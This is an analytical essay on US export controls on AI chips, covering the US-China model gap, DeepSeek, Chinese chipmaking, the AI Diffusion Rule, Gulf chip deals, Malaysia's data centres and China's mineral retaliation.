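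Both results can be right. A model can be excellent at building web pages, which Arena's users like to test, and much worse at a long attack on a computer system. The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in test scores or in months. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). But if the best models are all close to the maximum score, a few percentage points can represent many months of progress.

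Other estimates compare open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. These are relevant because leading Chinese developers usually release open models and American ones usually don't. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese models specifically.

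So the gap has stayed about the same or narrowed while the Chinese share of computing power was small and probably falling. This counts against the idea that the controls have crippled Chinese developers. It doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed completely if Chinese developers had had more chips.

Chinese developers may also have benefited indirectly from American computing power through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, a small gap between Chinese and American models partly reflects how easy it is to follow a leader, and a developer trying to overtake the leader would need more chips of its own.

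### Why both sides cite DeepSeek

People still cite DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 in arguments about the controls, though those models are far behind today's. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. It put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covered only the final training, not earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems, came out in January 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

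V3 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token, because it routed each token through a few specialised parts of its network. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, whereas using all the parameters would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and scheduled the work so that the H800's slower links delayed it less.

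Opponents of the controls cite this as proof that restrictions make Chinese engineers more inventive. Scarcity probably encouraged some of these techniques, especially those for slow links. But American developers can use the same methods on many more chips, so greater efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more.

Supporters of the controls point out that DeepSeek used American chips that the badly designed 2022 rule had allowed. Its 2,048 H800s were less than 2% of those Chinese customers had bought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. V3 is good evidence that a well-run company could train a strong model on a modest cluster of legal chips, but weak evidence of what would have happened if Nvidia had never sold the H800.

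DeepSeek's later attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is better evidence that access to Nvidia chips matters. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### What Chinese developers say and do

Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

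A longer interval between releases increases a developer's average lag, even if each new model is as good as it would otherwise have been. Suppose a Chinese developer's models are seven months behind when they come out. With six months between releases, its best model is on average ten months behind, because each one falls further behind until the next appears. With twelve months between releases, the average rises to thirteen.

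Moonshot's estimate is a forecast for a complete cut-off. The November rule on rented chips does not impose one, because smaller clusters don't need a licence. Moonshot also has an interest in making the rule look harmful to customers and data centre owners who could lobby against it, though it could equally want to play down the problem to reassure investors.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could push the release into 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. On 23 November Z.AI instead released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it perform like a model three or four times its size.

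Because of this overlap, if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the chip rule and how much to the measures against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two as a joint threat. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, only slightly more than CAISI's estimate from the spring.

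The rental market offers some evidence that doesn't depend on what developers say. The Business Times reported that the price of renting a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The 7% fall could have other causes, but it is what we would expect if Chinese customers were leaving.

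The New York Times reported that one such customer was Alibaba, for which a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. One of its readers rightly questions this. The chips exchange their results inside the data centre, so a developer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and wait for the finished model.

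Developers are also moving some of their work to Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. That many chips could plausibly do the arithmetic. If they were as fast as the Ascend 910C and achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, they could train even the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in about four months, and a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time would take much less time. DeepSeek's experience suggests that software and reliability are bigger obstacles.

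Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. This preference is fairly strong evidence that the controls put Chinese developers at a disadvantage, because companies would not pay smugglers' prices if Chinese chips were as good a choice.

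### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China's effort to make its own chips began long before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that the effort began years before the AI boom, but that Chinese chips have only recently begun to run popular models and train new ones.

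The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026 and says that China has sped up its work on a domestic supply chain. Part of this increase in share comes from Nvidia's absence, which Beijing's own purchase restrictions helped cause.

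If Huawei can't get enough HBM, extra orders from customers such as ByteDance can't increase its production this year. Epoch AI thinks that customer feedback could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, but that this process is still at an early stage.

Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit how many Huawei can make. Someone who accepts the self-sufficiency argument could therefore consistently support selling H200s to China while keeping the equipment controls. Many arguments about "the controls" ignore this difference between the rules on finished chips and the rules on manufacturing.

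There is some evidence that the manufacturing restrictions have also redirected Chinese investment. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, partly because SMIC can't make its transistors much smaller. The controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond the layers. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser chips by 2028.

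China could therefore become more self-sufficient while having less computing power than it would have had with free trade. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The controls may well have strengthened China's chip industry, but the industry would have to grow many times over to replace the chips Chinese developers could otherwise have bought.

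### Training, serving users and military use

Chinese developers have still trained very large models, such as Kimi K3, despite the controls. The controls have more likely limited how often developers can train such models and how many experiments they can run beforehand. Outsiders rarely see these effects because companies don't announce which ideas they lacked the chips to test.

The effect on running models for users is harder to judge, partly because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and understate some chips' usefulness for this work. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but which have as much memory bandwidth as almost 1.8 million H100s. Smuggled chips may also suit this work better than training, because the operator doesn't have to keep one huge cluster running, for which it would need Nvidia's help.

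A shortage of chips in China also does little to stop foreigners from using Chinese models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, so an American or Brazilian company can run the model on its own chips. Moonshot then earns less than it would by selling access, and has less money for its next model.

There is very little public evidence on military use, although BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds. K3's poor results in the cyber tests suggest that the Chinese military can't get the best available hacking assistant from a Chinese company. But the testers did not examine military systems, and the armed forces may have specialised models that outsiders haven't seen.

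The controls are unlikely to keep the Chinese military from getting enough chips for a few priority projects. One per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has equals about 18,000 H100s, enough to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in six or seven months. Many military programs, such as those that recognise vehicles in images, need far less. The controls could matter more if the armed forces wanted to run large models for hundreds of thousands of users, or if they depended on commercial developers whose models were delayed by the chip shortage.

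## How have other governments responded?

Most governments that depend on American chips have cooperated with the US rules, and some have also tried to reduce that dependence. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted security conditions and promised investment to get chips. Malaysia tells its data centres to comply but refuses to turn Chinese investors away. The European Union has announced large AI projects of its own, though its leading AI supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. China has retaliated with limits on mineral exports, and chip rules are now part of its trade talks with the United States.

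### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest attempt so far to set terms for the whole world. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but the terms depended on where the buyer was based. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes three groups of countries. Companies from 18 partners of the United States, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries, including Poland and Malaysia, faced terms between those two.

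Each country in the middle group had a limit of about 790 million TPP, or some 50,000 H100s, through 2027. Officials would normally approve licences up to that limit, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. A buyer could also get 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Data centre operators could get much more if BIS authorised them. An operator from a favoured country could build in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in favoured countries and no more than about 7% in any one other country. An operator with a million chips could have put about 70,000 in Malaysia. An operator from the middle group could qualify for the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*,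 neither allowance counted against the host country's limit.

The national limit of 50,000 H100s was therefore less strict than it sounded, because a country with several authorised operators could have had hundreds of thousands. But BIS would have decided which operators qualified, and they would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government applies to its own unclassified cloud systems. BIS also set requirements for their ownership, staff and supply chains.

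The rule was also the first American export control on model weights, the parameters that training produces. Without this control, a company could train a model in Texas and send the weights to a data centre that would not have qualified for the chips. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were already public. Companies from favoured countries were largely exempt.

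### Why the middle group objected

BIS put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the favoured group, including Germany but not Poland. Goods normally move between those two countries without customs checks, so the rule would have created an export control inside the EU's single market. The day the rule was published, two EU commissioners expressed concern and argued that unlimited sales to Europe were in America's interest. Poland and Switzerland asked Washington to reconsider.

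These governments had reason to object even if they never expected to reach the limit. A company choosing between Munich and Warsaw for a large data centre would have faced a limit and a licensing process only in Warsaw. Poland also hosts thousands of American soldiers, and its government could fairly ask why its data centres were a greater risk than Germany's.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, partly because of the damage to relations with such countries. The rule stayed in the regulations, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

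BIS promised a simpler replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule came only in November, together with the new limits on remote access.

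### Agreements with Gulf governments

The Trump administration has negotiated with governments one at a time instead of setting one rule for everyone. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing with American partners.

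To buy the chips, the UAE had to make security and investment commitments. The White House said the country had agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The first large authorisation for G42, its national company, was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Humain had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance.

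The UAE later got much better terms. Since July 2026, its government and approved companies, including G42, have been able to import AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Commerce Department cited the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld, 2026), but these reasons have little to do with whether chips could leak to China.

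Qatar made its own deal in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions requirements for physical security, remote access and know-your-customer checks, which BIS will monitor, but does not detail them. The announcement also links the deal to a 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

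The table separates what Washington has authorised from what companies plan:

| Recipient | Authorised | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | A 1-gigawatt cluster |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 600,000 Nvidia chips, with about 27,000 in a programme starting in late 2026 |
| QAI, Qatar's national AI company | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | |
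| American operators in Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 | |
| Nvidia's partners in Israel | | More than 200,000 chips by 2030 |

The Israeli figure in Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) is a company plan, not part of a government quota.

These figures don't show how many chips have arrived. In November 2025 Microsoft gave one of the few firm numbers for deliveries, saying it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE (about 6,800 H200s by TPP) and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Power gives some idea of how far the larger plans have to go. Humain's programme allows up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 GB300s would use about 110 megawatts, a ninth of the power planned for Stargate UAE.

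War is another risk for these projects. In October, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said the conflict with Iran had not changed the company's plans for the Middle East (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

The deals are large by the Diffusion Rule's standards. If Qatar's 300,000 chips were as fast as GB300s, they would equal about 760,000 H100s. That is 15 times the old national limit and more than a quarter of what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies together can use. However, G42 might have got more chips as an authorised operator under the rule than it did in 2025, since its 35,000 GB300s equal only about 88,000 H100s.

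I think the main difference between the Diffusion Rule and negotiated deals is how governments qualify. The rule published limits and conditions in advance, so a government could see what it had to do. A negotiated deal can fit a country's circumstances better, but it lets the US government ask for things unrelated to the chips' security. Two thirds of Qatar's allowance is for American operators, which BIS can supervise more easily but which also profit from the arrangement.

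### Promoting American AI abroad

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. If the department selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees.

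The order does not guarantee any specific number of chips, and a package still needs any export licences that apply. Such a package may appeal most to governments that can't assemble a system themselves. It would also tie them more closely to American suppliers, because a country that takes the models and software along with the chips has more to replace if relations deteriorate.

The State Department's related project, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel, the UAE and Qatar, signed a declaration under it. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of sensitive technologies and a proposal for five working groups, which is a fairly modest commitment.

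### Southeast Asia and Brazil

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the November 2026 licence requirement. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Malaysia approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion), or 35% of all approved investment.

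Much of this may never have been built anyway. The country's 117 data centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than the 2024 peak in electricity use for all of Peninsular Malaysia, which was roughly 20,000 megawatts. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators reserve power early to secure the price, often with half of it intended for Chinese customers. He thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. He is a single anonymous source, but investors have also become more careful. A property consultant in Johor, the main data centre region, said projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

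The Malaysian government's first response was to cooperate. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify the rules on licences and on services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, three of them under Malaysia. Malaysian officials then told data centres not to house or serve any of the seven. One of the seven, Alibaba's reported Johor supplier Speedmatrix, used a data centre of the Malaysian company YTL (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

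Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. "We have no other choice if we want to advance" the industry, he said of the American conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

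Anwar was describing a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States. The November rule covers shipments of American accelerators to data centres, and BIS can enforce much of it without Malaysia's agreement. His statement is therefore better evidence of Malaysia's general policy of keeping both American and Chinese investors than of its response to the November rule. Malaysia wants both because American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment approved in those nine months, and Chinese companies for about 38 billion.

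Singapore has cooperated mainly through law enforcement, with its fraud charges of 2025 and its own investigation of Megaspeed.

In Indonesia, the rule threatens the business of providing computing power to Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 Nvidia racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which a Shanghai company was to use. At a TPP of 40,000 each, the chips total 92 million, almost eight times what a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

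TikTok, which belongs to ByteDance, plans large projects in Thailand and Brazil. Thailand approved one worth $3.8 billion in January 2025, and TikTok later announced an investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a site in north-eastern Brazil. The exemption for recommender systems might cover some of the computing power rented for these projects, but a Chinese-owned company would still need a licence to buy the chips.

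### Plans to depend less on American chips

The largest sum announced in Europe is the European Commission's February 2025 plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These sites would give European developers computing power that European operators control, but the operators would still depend on American suppliers, since the obvious chips to use come from Nvidia or AMD.

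The money already committed shows the same problem. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in September 2025, costs about €500 million to build and run and contains some 24,000 Nvidia chips. DARE, a European programme that designs processors and AI chips, has a budget of €240 million for its first three years, less than Nvidia spends on research in a week.

Malaysia has also looked for alternatives. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, a long-term investment in local skills. Two months later a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei's chips would have been a much quicker substitute for Nvidia's, but the withdrawal suggests that the government considered them too politically risky.

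### China's retaliation

China's strongest weapon is its control of minerals, including nearly all of the world's raw gallium, which chipmakers use in radar and power electronics. It has also investigated American companies. The timing links several of its measures to chip controls:

| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day; antitrust investigation of Nvidia within a week |
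| 29 September 2025: Entity List restrictions extended to affiliates | On 9 October, licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value |
| November 2026: limits on remote access and the five-country licence requirement | Threat of countermeasures |

China's October 2025 measure used much the same method as America's foreign direct product rule. A factory in Germany could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to a customer in France because of the magnets inside. The day after China announced the measure, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

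After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October rules and the ban on the three minerals. The White House said China would also take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies. In exchange, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American restrictions on affiliates for a year.

This was an important change because American officials had long said that export controls were a national security matter and not negotiable. The July 2025 decision on the H20, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked to rare-earth magnets, had already weakened that position. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the trade truce has a deadline of 10 January 2027, the same date the extended suspension of the affiliates rule ends.

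The November 2026 rule came out days before Trump visited Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi was still unusually warm towards Trump at the summit. An economist quoted by China Money Network said officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions in the Trump administration and saw the President as their best hope of stopping more controls.

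Trump and Xi left the chip dispute unresolved in Shenzhen, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China could still retaliate easily by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire in late November. The leaders' September summit had started a bilateral dialogue on AI but had also left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

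The negotiations also affect countries that have no part in them. A Malaysian operator that turns away a Chinese customer to comply with the November rule could find in January that Trump has relaxed it in exchange for minerals.

### Cooperation, hedging or both?

G42 is the best evidence that conditions can change a government's or company's behaviour. In late 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. The Diffusion Rule did not yet exist, but exporting American chips to the UAE already required a licence. G42 gave up something valuable, and part of its eventual reward was licence-free access in 2026.

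Governments are more likely to cooperate in this way because they lack alternatives to American chips. Huawei can't make enough accelerators for China, let alone for the Gulf or Malaysia, and Europe has nothing comparable to sell. If Huawei had hundreds of thousands of chips to export, Anwar might not feel he had "no other choice". Current compliance therefore shows that American chips are hard to replace, but not that governments accept the reasons for the controls.

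Frequent changes encourage hedging even among governments that comply:

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Almost no limits | No licence needed |
| Poland | National limit | No licence needed |
| UAE | National limit | No licence for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | National limit | Licence needed, with a negotiated quantity for Humain |
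| Malaysia | National limit | Licence needed, except for American-owned companies |

(The limit on renting to Chinese companies and the headquarters test apply in all five.)

Malaysia's experience could discourage other governments from cooperating. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips, partly in response to US complaints about smuggling. Sixteen months later, the United States imposed a new licence requirement on it anyway. BIS can argue that the permits had not removed the risk of diversion, and the Megaspeed case supports that argument. But BIS has not said publicly what Malaysia would have to do to be removed from the list, so the Malaysian government has little reason to expect that stricter enforcement would make it easier for its companies to get chips.
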